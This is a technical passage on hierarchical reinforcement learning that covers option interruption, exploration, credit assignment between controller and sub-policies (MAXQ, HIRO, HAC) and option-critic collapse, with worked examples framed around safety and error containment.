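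Harm that the reward leaves out cannot trigger an interruption. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The value of continuing stays the same as the robot heads for the vase, so the controller lets it continue. Interruption could even cause such an accident. Suppose the designer of the landmark task had placed the landmarks to lead the robot around a glass cabinet. An agent that ran each option to its end would stay on the straight lines between landmarks, while an interrupting agent would cut the corner and might hit the cabinet. Its return would still improve, as the theorem guarantees.

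Even if the reward includes the harm, a higher expected return can come with more accidents. Suppose continuing the current option is safe and worth 4.0. Another option is worth 6.0 if it goes well, but 5% of the time the robot falls, for a return of −20. Its value is 0.95 × 6.0 − 0.05 × 20 = 4.7, so the controller switches, which raises the chance of a fall from zero to 5%. *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* describes a larger test, in which a simulated plane observed sites in changing weather and lost 100 points if it ran out of fuel. Over 100 missions, interruption earned significantly more on average than running each option to its end. An average like this can rise even if the plane crashes more often, as long as the extra observations are worth enough.

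The theorem also assumes that the values are correct. Suppose continuing with open-door is truly worth 4.0 and switching is worth 5.5, so the controller should interrupt. If it overvalues continuing by 2.0, it compares 6.0 with 5.5 and leaves open-door in charge, which lowers the expected return by 1.5. Only the difference between the two errors affects the choice. If the controller overvalued both options by 2.0, it would compare 6.0 with 7.5 and interrupt correctly. A controller that undervalues a sub-policy can make the opposite mistake and keep interrupting it when it is working well.

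Errors of this kind are probably most common where a safeguard matters most. If every door opened during training, the controller's estimate of the value of pushing on a handle will still be high at the first jammed door. Neither the controller nor the sub-policy has experience with jammed doors, so the controller detects the problem only if the state shows that something is wrong and it has learned what that sign means for the return.

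A wrong value estimate can also last forever. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) analyses an agent with two options. The good one gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the bad one always gives 1/2. The agent starts by trying the good option twice and then the bad one twice. With probability 1/16, both trials of the good option give 0, so its estimated value is 0 while the bad option is running. The agent's exploration rule will eventually propose the good option again because it has had so few trials. But the interruption test compares only the estimated values, 1/2 for continuing and 0 for switching, so the bad option keeps control. The agent never tries the good option again, and from then on it earns an average of 1/4 less per step than the good option would give.

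An agent that chooses again at every step avoids this trap because it always follows its exploration rule. Liu and Jing prove that its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They also give a case where the interruption test does better because it stops the agent from trying an option that really is worse. Their analysis is relevant to options that learn their own termination conditions by maximising return. For error containment, it means that two unlucky trials early in training can permanently stop the controller from using a sub-policy that works.

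Some evidence suggests that learned interruption responds to unexpected events. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) measured the delay between random events and the next interruption, over 500 episodes for each trained model. In a task where a ship waits for a drawbridge, many interruptions came within 100 steps of the bridge starting to open. Few came immediately, since the ship could not pass for the first 63 steps. In another task, where moving platforms could freeze, the link between events and interruptions was weaker, perhaps because a frozen platform does not always require a new plan. This behaviour is sensible for maximising return, but it means that an unexpected event does not in itself return control to the controller.

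A designer who wants control back in specific situations can write a rule that ignores the value estimates. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter that abandons its learned policy and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. They consider this effective when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. The rule must also specify what happens next. Suddenly stopping can be far from passive for someone carrying a heavy box, they note, and the same is true of a robot that lets go of a half-open fire door. Li and colleagues' patrol gives some idea of how much worse fixed rules perform. A simple threshold rule resolved 47.6% of alarms and a more elaborate one 53.9%, compared with 62.8% for the learned policy. The rules still did much better than waiting for each phase to end, and a person can read and check them.

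### Why an agent might commit anyway

Call-and-return is still the most common arrangement, even though choosing again at every step is never worse in expectation. One reason is that deciding takes computation. Klissarov and colleagues note that a high-level choice may require a pass through a large network, a planning computation or a language model's reasoning. An agent that commits to each option does this only once per option. Interrupting too much while options are still being learned may also shrink them to a single step each, leaving a flat agent. Researchers have countered this with a penalty for deliberating, and *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) describes an earlier method by Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor that adds a term to discourage very short options.

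The other reason is exploration. A robot that makes 100 random one-cell moves on an open floor typically ends up about ten cells from its start, while one that commits to a direction can travel 100. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* cites Ryan's 2002 observation that persisting with an option is a kind of exploration. The agent tries a whole course of action that it would abandon if it always did what currently looked best.

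This benefit disappears if the interruption test stays on. Suppose the controller's usual choice is worth 5, and it tries an option that it values at 3 to learn more about it. At the next step, continuing still looks worth about 3 and choosing again looks worth about 5, so the controller drops the option after one step. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, agents that chose again at every step from the start of training learned less well than agents that committed to their options. Liu and Jing therefore recommend letting options run to their end while the agent gathers experience, and choosing again at every step once the agent is in use.

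The controller would have no power to interrupt during training, which is a safety concern because the sub-policies are least competent then and its own estimates are least reliable. Amodei and colleagues warned about this form of exploration in 2016, writing that strategies that explore coherently over long periods could do more harm than random actions, because "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions."

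Suppose a flat agent controls the delivery robot and picks one motor command in ten at random. Each random command lasts a tenth of a second, and the next one usually corrects it. A hierarchical agent makes five decisions in a two-minute delivery, so an average option runs for 24 seconds. If it picks one option in ten at random, it spends about the same share of its time exploring, but each random choice leaves a competent sub-policy controlling the robot for about 24 seconds. Random commands might make the flat agent's robot twitch near the top of the stairs, whereas a well-trained cross-room option with a badly chosen target could drive the robot straight to them.

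Coherent exploration does help safety in one way, by leaving far fewer choices to check. Amodei and colleagues doubt that people can vet exploratory actions when an agent takes too many or acts too quickly. A person could not review 1,200 motor commands in two minutes but might manage five options, especially if only the exploratory ones needed approval. Amodei and colleagues also suggest exploring in simulation, or letting the agent explore freely only where it could recover from even the worst action. Options make the second suggestion harder to follow, because the whole 24-second run has to stay within the safe region. Unless someone has checked every state the run might reach, the robot needs a stopping rule that stays active while it explores, such as a minimum distance from the stairs.

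## Assigning credit and blame between levels

After a failed run, learning should change whatever caused the failure and leave the rest of the agent alone. The agent must therefore work out both which moment in the run led to the failure and which level was responsible. The controller may have chosen a bad sub-policy, or a sub-policy may have carried out a good choice badly.

Hierarchy makes it easier to find when something went wrong, because there are fewer decisions to review. Klissarov and colleagues add that the agent then only has to look for a low-level mistake within the step that went wrong. If a delivery robot's log shows that its open-door option ran to the 30-second limit, the search narrows from 1,200 motor commands to 300.

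When a hierarchical agent fails, someone has to work out which level was at fault, a problem that a flat agent does not have. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the limitations of hierarchical methods, and the same problem arises when one language model delegates to another. Suppose the controller sends the robot to a door with a stiff handle. The open-door sub-policy pushes for thirty seconds and times out, so the parcel arrives late. A firmer grip would have opened the door, but there was also an unlocked door to the same room further along the corridor. The controller may have chosen the wrong door, given what open-door can do, or open-door may have mishandled an ordinary stiff handle. Changing either would have prevented the delay, and the record of the run is consistent with both explanations.

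Which level gets the blame affects what the robot does next. If only the controller changes, the robot always takes the detour and open-door never practises on stiff handles. If only open-door changes, the controller keeps sending the robot to a door it can't yet open. Ordinary learning changes both, because the controller lowers its estimate for open-door at that door while open-door lowers its estimate for the grip it used. The controller may then stop choosing open-door for stiff handles before open-door learns to turn them.

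### Splitting a value between parent and child

MAXQ, the method that splits the value function to match the division into subtasks, stores what happens during a subtask separately from what happens afterwards. If a parent subtask i calls a child a in state s, Dietterich writes the value of that choice as

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while the child runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the discounted reward it expects from when the child finishes until the parent finishes. If the child has children of its own, V(a, s) splits in the same way, down to the primitive actions.

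In Dietterich's taxi example, each action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. The taxi is one square south of its passenger, whose destination is seven moves from the pick-up point. The root task calls a subtask for getting the passenger, which calls the navigation subtask, which moves the taxi north. The value of the starting state is then the sum of four numbers:

- −1 for the move north
- 0 for completing the navigation subtask, which that move finishes
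- −1 for completing the get subtask, which still needs a pick-up
- 12 for completing the root task, which earns 20 after seven more moves and a put-down

The total is 10, which is the get subtask's value of −2 plus 12. If traffic made the taxi's journey to the passenger three moves longer, the get subtask's value would fall to −5 and the 12 would stay the same.

This helps to show when a loss occurred, but it doesn't always identify the cause. Suppose open-door normally takes three steps, for a total reward of −3, and the rest of the delivery is worth 8, so choosing open-door is worth 5. If a stiff handle makes it take seven steps, V falls from −3 to −7 and the total falls to 1. If open-door instead finishes on time but leaves the arm out, and cross-room then needs four extra steps to drive around the furniture, C falls from 8 to 4 and the total is again 1. Open-door caused both losses, but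 the second appears in the completion function, where it is hard to distinguish from losses that cross-room causes by itself.

### Pseudo-rewards and two kinds of optimality

Dietterich usually set a subtask's pseudo-reward to 0 for ending in a goal state and to a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else. This penalty trains the open-door sub-policy to open doors, but it would mislead the controller if it were included in the controller's reward. A timeout with a true reward of −5 would appear to have a reward of −105, and the controller might take a long detour to avoid a small chance of a timeout.

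Dietterich's algorithm learns two completion functions for each subtask. The subtask chooses its actions using the function that includes the pseudo-reward, an artificial reward, while the levels above estimate the subtask's value using the function that leaves it out. The pseudo-reward therefore shapes the subtask's behaviour without distorting the estimates of the levels above. Feudal learning separates the levels further by hiding the task reward from the lower ones.

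A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward possible within the given hierarchy. A recursively optimal policy can fall short of this if a pseudo-reward is badly chosen, even when every subtask learns perfectly. Dietterich's example is a maze of two rooms connected by an upper and a lower door, with the goal in the right-hand room. Each move earns a reward of −1, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The subtask for leaving the left-hand room has a pseudo-reward of 0 at either door, so it learns to use the nearer one, even where the upper door would give a shorter route to the goal.

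Suppose the robot starts two moves from the lower door and four from the upper. It leaves by the lower door for a total reward of −8, when the upper door would have given −6. The error is in the pseudo-reward, not in either level. The subtask took the shortest path out of the room, as specified, and the root task had no other way to leave. Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower would correct the error, but the programmer would have to know these values in advance. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and revises them automatically, but it has to solve the hierarchical problem repeatedly, which can take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

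A slightly different specification could trap the robot forever. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room counts either reaching the goal or leaving the room as success. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left-hand room, where the other subtask sends it out again. Each subtask succeeds every time, so the problem would not appear in a log of successes and failures.

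Dietterich accepted recursive optimality because it lets the agent learn each subtask without considering where it will be used. This can also help contain errors. If someone moves the goal, a recursively optimal subtask for leaving the left-hand room stays the same, and earlier tests of it still apply, whereas a hierarchically optimal one might have to change which door it uses. The designer gives up some reward so that changes in one part of the task don't alter behaviour in another.

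### Deciding which subtask pays a penalty

Dietterich describes what he calls the "hierarchical credit assignment problem", which arises when he gives the taxi a fuel tank. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and running out before delivering the passenger ends the run with a penalty of 20. The root task can call a new subtask that drives to a filling station. The decision to refuel seems to belong to the root, so the navigation subtask should be able to ignore the fuel level and find the shortest route.

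But the penalty arrives during a move, while the navigation subtask is running. If that subtask's state leaves out the fuel level, it can't consistently predict the penalty. Suppose the taxi runs out of fuel on one in twenty moves north from a particular square. The average reward for that move falls from −1 to −2, and the taxi may learn to avoid the square, even though the square has nothing to do with running out of fuel.

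Dietterich has the programmer divide the reward by hand. The primitive moves keep their ordinary reward of −1, and the root task receives the 20-point penalty for running out of fuel. The navigation subtask can then ignore the fuel level, while the root learns when to refuel. He found it straightforward to divide the reward in every problem he had studied, and left an automatic method to future research.

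When the reward is divided this way, the designer decides in advance which level to penalize for a failure. This works well if the designer is right about which level can prevent it. For the delivery robot, the designer could similarly assign the penalty for a dead battery to the controller, which decides when to dock. If open-door then pushes at a jammed handle until the battery dies, the controller receives most of the penalty and open-door receives only a small one for each push. The controller might learn to dock earlier, which would give open-door more charge to use up pushing at the handle.

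### Why the controller's experience goes out of date

Blame is harder to assign when both levels are learning. Dietterich's convergence proof works upwards from the primitive actions. As each subtask's policy converges, the results of calling it become predictable, so the policy of the subtask above can converge too. Switching between equally good policies can disrupt this process. For example, if open-door has two equally fast ways to open a door that leave the robot in different positions, switching between them changes the position from which the parent subtask continues. Dietterich therefore requires every subtask to break ties in a fixed order.

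Many later methods train neural networks at both levels simultaneously and store past experience in a replay buffer, so that they can learn from each run many times. Old experience can mislead the controller because the sub-policies have changed since it was recorded. Suppose the controller's buffer holds 1,000 attempts to open doors. The open-door sub-policy succeeded in 20% of the first 800 and, after improving, in 90% of the last 200. The buffer's average success rate is 34%, so a controller that learns from all the attempts equally will badly underestimate the current sub-policy.

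The results of the controller's choices change even though the environment's rules do not, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. It also affects the lower level. *S3* (2026), a paper on choosing subgoals, points out that the sub-policy has to learn to reach subgoals that keep changing as the controller learns. Non-stationarity makes errors harder to contain, because a fault can keep influencing the controller long after training has removed it from the sub-policy.

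### Rewriting what the controller asked for

The simplest remedy is to discard old experience, but then the agent needs many more runs. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces HIRO, a method that keeps the old runs but changes the record of what the controller requested. The controller periodically sets a subgoal, expressed as a desired change in the robot's position and posture, and the sub-policy earns more reward the closer it gets.

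Suppose the controller once gave cross-room a goal of driving four metres, and cross-room, still untrained, managed only one. Now that it is trained, cross-room would drive the full four metres given the same goal, and would repeat its old motor commands only for a goal of about one metre. HIRO therefore changes the recorded goal to one metre, so the controller can learn from what happened without lowering its estimate of four-metre goals.

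To choose the new label, HIRO compares ten candidates. One is the original subgoal, another is the change the robot actually achieved, and the other eight are random variations on that achieved change. For each candidate, HIRO works out what today's sub-policy would have done at every step of the old run, then keeps the candidate that minimises

Σ ‖aᵢ − π(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is the recorded action in state sᵢ, and π(sᵢ, gᵢ) is the action today's sub-policy would take there. The subgoal gᵢ changes as the robot moves, so that the destination stays the same.

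Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. After up to 10 million training steps, its best policies reached the end of a maze 99% of the time. They succeeded 92% of the time when the ant had to push a block out of its path, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. The earlier hierarchical methods in the comparison mostly scored close to zero on these tasks.

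Some of this success came from other parts of the design. Agents trained without relabelling often did quite well, and the benefit of relabelling was clear mainly on the two block-pushing tasks. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the sub-policy for 2 million steps and then freezing it, which removes the problem. This worked better than HIRO on a simpler task, collecting apples while avoiding bombs, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needed different movements at different stages. Freezing a sub-policy protects it from errors in later training, but also prevents it from learning things it could learn only in the later stages.

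### Assuming that the lower level is already competent

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) developed a different solution, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), at about the same time in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. HAC trains each level as if the levels below it were already optimal. When a sub-policy misses its subgoal, HAC records the state the sub-policy reached as the subgoal the controller requested. The altered record then shows the sub-policy going exactly where the controller sent it, as an optimal one would. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes this as "pretending" that the lower level is optimal, and notes that HAC is meant for static environments.

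HAC and HIRO label past runs differently when a partly trained sub-policy has a consistent flaw. Suppose cross-room currently overshoots, driving one metre when asked for 0.8. If an old run covered one metre, HIRO would label it as a request for about 0.8 metres, since that request would produce the same movement now. HAC would label it as a request for one metre. HIRO's controller therefore learns to allow for the overshoot and has to relearn once training removes it. HAC's controller learns as if cross-room already drove the distance requested, which is wrong now but will be right once the overshoot is gone.

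Every record that HAC relabels shows the sub-policy reaching its subgoal, so the controller gets no evidence that a subgoal is too far away and may give impossible subgoals high values. Levy and colleagues added subgoal testing to correct this. In 30% of cases, the levels below must follow their current policies without the random variation they normally use to explore. If they miss the subgoal within the permitted number of attempts, H, the controller receives a penalty of −H.

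With the random variation turned off, a miss can no longer be the result of exploration at the lower level, but the test still doesn't distinguish an impossible subgoal from one that the sub-policy hasn't learned to reach yet. Levy and colleagues rely on the altered records to outnumber the penalties. Suppose H is 5, so each penalty is −5, and the altered records give a reachable subgoal a value of −2. If there are nine such records for every failed test, the estimate settles near 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3, which slightly discourages the controller from using that subgoal. An impossible subgoal gets only penalties, so its value falls to −5.

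The experiments support testing subgoals in this way. Without any tests, controllers learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach. Levy and colleagues also tried penalising every miss, which blamed controllers for random exploratory actions they did not choose. Performance was also significantly worse in this case, probably because the controllers became too cautious and set subgoals very close by.

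HAC agents with three levels did better than those with two, which did better than flat agents, in all of the tasks tested. The two-level version of HAC also outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. But HAC, unlike HIRO, used a second kind of relabelling, which replaces the final goal with a state the agent reached so that every run contains a success. The comparison therefore doesn't show which treatment of the controller's old data is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the relabelling methods more directly on an ant maze. Both led to faster learning than no relabelling, and HIRO's did better than HAC's.

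HAC's main safety weakness is that its controller's reward can't depend on the path the robot takes. The controller receives a reward of −1 each time it sets a subgoal and the robot doesn't reach the final goal. If one cross-room policy drives safely to a desk and another knocks over a chair on the way, the controller's records of the two trips are identical. This restriction is necessary because the path an optimal sub-policy would have taken is unknown, but it means the controller can't learn to avoid subgoals that are dangerous to reach.

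### Later attempts to separate the levels

HIRO does count rewards earned along the way, but Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* that a relabelled run updates the value of the new subgoal, not the one the controller chose. In the four-metre example, HIRO updates the value of asking for one metre. It does not directly update the value of asking for four metres, which the controller needs to know.

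The method relies on a motor command having the same effect whichever subgoal was active when the robot issued it, so a recorded step stays valid after the sub-policy changes. It estimates the value of a subgoal at every step, given the time left before the controller chooses again. It learns the effects of individual actions from old data, then uses them to evaluate the action that the current sub-policy would take. This resembles intra-option learning, in which one stream of actions updates the values of many options.

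On the task with the chasm, this method succeeded 32.8% of the time after 10 million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own implementation of HIRO. With five training runs for each, the 95% interval for the improvement was wide, from 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. Their HIRO result is far below the 66% that Nachum and colleagues reported for the best policies in their runs, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. On the other block-pushing task, the new method succeeded 14% of the time and HIRO never did, but the interval for the improvement included zero.

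Other researchers avoid non-stationarity by training the levels separately. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) reports that many modern methods do this, but still calls non-stationarity a core challenge when the levels learn together. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a drawback of separate training, a mismatch between levels that each learned from a fixed dataset. The high-level planner may produce plans that the low-level controller can't carry out. This failure comes from how the levels work together, so testing either one alone might not reveal it.

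In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), the lower level does not learn, so the high-level controller has a fixed problem from the start. The controller's past experience stays valid, and its bad choices cannot corrupt the lower level. But only a person can correct a fault in the lower level.

*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) proves that two levels can learn together and converge in a version of feudal learning where the controller sets a goal every T steps. The right value for each level depends on the other's policy, so one level learns on a faster time scale. The slower level then changes little enough for the faster one to keep up. The proof that the values remain finite and converge assumes that the states, actions and goals are finite in number and that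 the agent learns from data generated by its current policies. The second assumption excludes the large buffers of old experience that HIRO and HAC were designed to use.

The two levels converge to an equilibrium, where neither can improve on its own objective while the other stays the same. The agent may still do its task less well than it could, since the designer chooses the lower level's reward. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that non-stationarity remains a fundamental challenge and that understanding of it is limited, both in theory and in experiments.

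### Keeping a correction local

Even if the agent finds the right component to correct, its learning rule may change others as well. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three cooks who make burritos. One heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and the third wraps the burrito. If customers fall ill from bad meat, their complaints should change only how the second cook works, because the tortillas and the wrapping were fine.

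Chang and colleagues treat each possible decision as a separate component and ask whether the feedback to one is independent of the feedback to the others. Given the record of the run and the agent's current policies, the feedback to two components is not independent if knowing one would allow a shorter description of the other. They can't calculate this directly, so they draw the learning rule as a graph of which quantities depend on which. Under their assumptions, the feedback is independent only if no hidden quantity in the graph feeds into more than one component's update. A designer can check this before training.

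Whether an algorithm passes depends on how it calculates its updates:

| Learning rule | Independent feedback? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient methods | No | The probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, so their updates share a term |
| Value methods that add up rewards over several steps | No | Updates at different steps share the same sum |
| Value methods that look one step ahead, such as Q-learning | Yes, unless two states in the run lead to the same next state | Each update uses only its own step and the value of the next state |

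Independent feedback is not enough if the components share weights, because updating one also changes the others. Q-learning with a table of separate values meets both requirements, but the usual version, which uses one neural network for all actions, does not.

Suppose a robot makes three decisions to deliver a parcel. It crosses a room, opens a door and crosses the next room, and it earns 1 if the parcel arrives. After many successes, each decision has a value of 1. One day a fallen shelf blocks the second room and the delivery earns 0. With a step size of 0.1, a method that uses the total return lowers all three values to 0.9. A one-step method lowers only the last decision's value to 0.9, because it compares each of the first two decisions with the value of the state it led to, which is still 1.

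With one-step learning, the loss can spread backwards on later runs, but only if the robot has no equally good option in the second room. If it can take a detour that is also worth 1, the value of opening the door never changes. Otherwise, opening the door has become less useful, and its value should fall.

Chang and colleagues tested this on small tasks with two or three decisions. They trained agents to solve a task, then changed it so that only one decision had to be different. Their modular method used one-step updates and a separate network for each action. When the last of three decisions had to change, it adapted 13.9 times faster than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, although both had learned the original task at a similar speed. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action also adapted more slowly. It unlearned the first two decisions, which had been correct,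 and had to relearn them.

In another test, agents learned one task, then a second that used different actions, and then returned to the first. The modular method relearned the first task more than ten times faster than ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well, so separate networks were enough. The independence also applies only within a single update. Over many updates, the components influence one another through the experience they produce, as a controller and its sub-policies do.

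These results suggest that many hierarchical agents would fail the learning test for error containment. Matthews and colleagues' NetHack agent shares one network between its levels. The option-critic trains its options by policy gradient on the task reward, so a failure anywhere in a run can affect every option that took part. A designer could use separate networks and one-step updates, but rewards would then take many more runs to influence early decisions. Liu and Jing gave multi-step updates 95% of the weight in their main experiments on learning subgoal values, so there is some tension between learning well and keeping corrections local.

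With independent feedback, the wrong sub-policy can also get the blame. Suppose cross-room parks the robot at a bad angle for the handle, and the controller's state omits the angle. Open-door fails, and its value at that door falls. Because the state looks the same after a good or bad approach, the agent can't trace the failure to how cross-room parked. If the state included the angle, the agent could learn that the badly parked position is worth less, and the designer could add the angle to cross-room's pseudo-reward.

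## Learning sub-policies from experience

A designer specified what open-door and cross-room should do, so when something goes wrong, an engineer can compare each option's behavior with its specification. Agents can also learn their sub-policies from scratch. The designer may then choose only the number of options, and training determines what each one does and when it stops. This avoids specification mistakes, such as a pseudo-reward that sends the robot through the wrong door, but it leaves the engineer with no description to check each option against.

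### The option-critic architecture

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind. Each option has a policy and a termination condition, both with adjustable parameters. A critic estimates option values, much as in intra-option Q-learning, and the agent repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises its expected return. The method needs no subgoals or pseudo-rewards.

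For the parameters θ of the sub-policies, that direction is

Σ over s, o of μ(s, o) × Σ over a of [∂π(a | s, o)/∂θ] × Q(s, o, a)

Here μ(s, o) measures how often the agent is in state s with option o running, with later visits counting for less. The derivative ∂π/∂θ is the rate at which the probability of action a changes with θ. Q(s, o, a) is the expected return from taking action a while o is running, including rewards that arrive after o stops.

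Suppose the robot can open a door in three steps and leave its arm out, or in five steps and fold the arm. Each step has a reward of −1, and the rest of the delivery is worth 4 with the arm out and 8 with it folded. A pseudo-reward for opening doors in fewer steps favours the three-step method. Option-critic learns to fold the arm because it optimises the total, which is −3 + 4 = 1 with the arm out and −5 + 8 = 3 with it folded. Its sub-policies therefore take account of the hand-off, but they also depend on what comes next. If someone clears the furniture that made the outstretched arm a problem, further training may change how the robot opens doors.

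For the parameters ϑ of the termination conditions, the direction is

−Σ over s′, o of μ(s′, o) × [∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ] × A(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

μ weights each state s′ by how often the agent arrives there while o is running, and A is the advantage of continuing with o over choosing again. The update makes stopping less likely where A is positive and more likely where it is negative, which lengthens or shortens the option. The interruption test makes the same comparison but ends only the current run, whereas this update changes the option itself.

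Suppose an option stops in some state with probability β = 0.5, continuing is worth 5, and choosing again is worth 7. The advantage of continuing is then 5 − 7 = −2. With the usual sigmoid for β and a step size of 1, one update raises β to 0.62. If continuing were worth 9 instead, the update would lower β to 0.38.

Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four rooms by moving the goal after 1,000 episodes. Across 350 runs, it learned the original task about as quickly as two flat agents and recovered faster after the goal moved. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. With eight options, it outscored DQN, a well-known flat method, on three of four Atari games. Researchers still build on option-critic. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for example, applies it to networks that route each input to a few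 of many specialised parts.

### How the hierarchy collapses

Options trained this way often shrink until each lasts a single step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP, so maximising return gives the agent no lasting reason to keep options long. Also, if V(s′) is the value of the best available option, the running option's advantage is never positive, so the termination update can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Even when two options are equally good, estimation errors will make the running one look worse about half the time, and each such error makes it more likely to stop.

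Engineers can detect this collapse by checking whether mean option length falls towards one step. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that, without a countermeasure, the termination rate on Atari games quickly rose to 100%. Engineers should count terminations when measuring option length, because if a controller stops an option at every step and immediately selects it again, a log of the active option will look like one long run.

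A single option can also take over the whole task. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, explain that the agent mostly practices the option that looks best, which improves it further, while the termination rule cuts the others off before the agent has explored them properly. In their two-option tests on simulated robots, only one option stayed in use.

*Learning Abstract Options* (Riemer, Liu and Tesauro, 2018) reports a milder case in an agent with 16 options that played 21 Atari games. Two options accounted for 54% of its playing time, and five others for 0.7% each. On average, the agent switched options every 3.4 to 5.5 steps, depending on the game. Measuring how long each option runs and how often the agent switches would not detect another problem that Kamat and Precup describe, in which several options become near copies of one another. Detecting that requires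 comparing the actions the options choose in the same states.

Both collapses weaken containment. If every option lasts one step, a person overseeing a two-minute delivery is back to reviewing 1,200 choices instead of five. If one option does everything, a fault in it can affect the whole delivery, and the controller has no other trained option to switch to.

### Making options last and differ

Harb and colleagues discourage short options with a deliberation cost, a penalty η each time an option terminates. With η = 0.02, the penalty averages 0.02 per step for an option that lasts one step and 0.001 per step for one that lasts twenty. The termination update replaces the advantage A with A + η, so it shortens an option only if continuing is worse than choosing again by more than η.

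In the maze game Amidar, the agent then kept its options for long stretches and ended them mainly at intersections. Final scores on four games were usually higher with a cost than without one, but they depended heavily on its size:

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
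| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

These scores come from a version that includes only the immediate penalty for switching. Another version, which also includes penalties for future switches, scored 8,700 on Asterix with a penalty of 0.025 and 2,450 with a penalty of 0.03. The right penalty also depends on the size of the rewards, so a designer has to find it again for each task. The margin affects safety because it stops noise from ending a good option but also keeps a slightly bad one running.

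In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) train sub-policies to maximise the task reward, but train termination conditions only to make each option's final state predictable. They measure predictability by the entropy of the final state, which is 2 bits for an option that ends equally often in four states and 0 for one that always ends in the same state. In goal-directed tasks, options with lower entropy tended to be more useful for planning.

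This objective suits hand-offs because the next sub-policy has fewer starting states to handle and an engineer has fewer to test. However, it does not depend on which state the option ends in, so an open-door option that always finished stuck against the door would score perfectly. An option that never stops could also satisfy the objective. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, but they had no general way to rule it out.

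Other methods reward options for differing from one another. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) trains when options terminate so that they become more diverse, using an estimate of which option ran from only its start and end states. Kamat and Precup add a bonus to the task reward when two options would choose different actions in the same state, and make options more likely to stop where they differ more than usual. After the goal moved in the four-rooms environment, their agent recovered almost 70 steps faster than option-critic. On simulated robots, it learned more slowly than option-critic at first because it was training both options, but it later performed better and kept both in use. Near a staircase, though, such a bonus could favour a second option that behaves differently even if only one behaviour is safe.

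Options can also specialise in different parts of the problem, as the interest functions of Khetarpal and colleagues encourage. Abdulhai (2021), in *Factored State Abstraction for Option Learning*, restricts what each option considers. Her example is a maze with 16 states and four actions, where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A flat agent searches among 4¹⁶ (about 4 billion) policies. By her count, adding three options that each consider every state raises this to 12¹⁶ (about 2 × 10¹⁷). If the options consider only 8, 3 and 4 states, the total falls to 4⁸ + 4³ + 4⁴ = 65,856.

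In her experiments on small mazes, separate options learned to handle the key, the door and the goal, and the agent outperformed both option-critic and a flat agent. The benefit was small on a simulated arm whose state was already simple. An option that ignores most of the state is easier to test, but it might ignore something that matters for safety, such as a person standing in the doorway.

### Good scores from broken options

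Liu and Jing call the deliberation cost and the predictability objective stopgaps because both hold down the stopping probability without removing the reason it rises. In *When Do Options Help?*, they also forced every option to stop after each step, to test whether option-critic needs options that last longer. In one version of the four rooms, using eight options instead of one cut the average journey from about 960 steps to about 120, whether the options learned when to stop or were forced to stop after each step.

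They attribute most of the benefit of having several options to redundancy. The original settings for this task turned tiny differences in estimated value into near-certain choices, and the sub-policies hardly explored, so an option could settle on the first action that looked good in a state and never try another. In a harder version of the grid, which often moved the agent at random, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states. Using eight options instead of one left that figure unchanged, but it cut the share of states where every option was wrong from 59% to 4%, and the average journey from 960 steps to 221.

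In one sense this contains errors, since one option's fault does less damage if another can take over. The options' faults overlapped somewhat, so having eight options was about as good as having six with unrelated faults. The controller also has to pick a working option, and with eight to choose from, it picked a broken one in 43% of states when a usable one was available.

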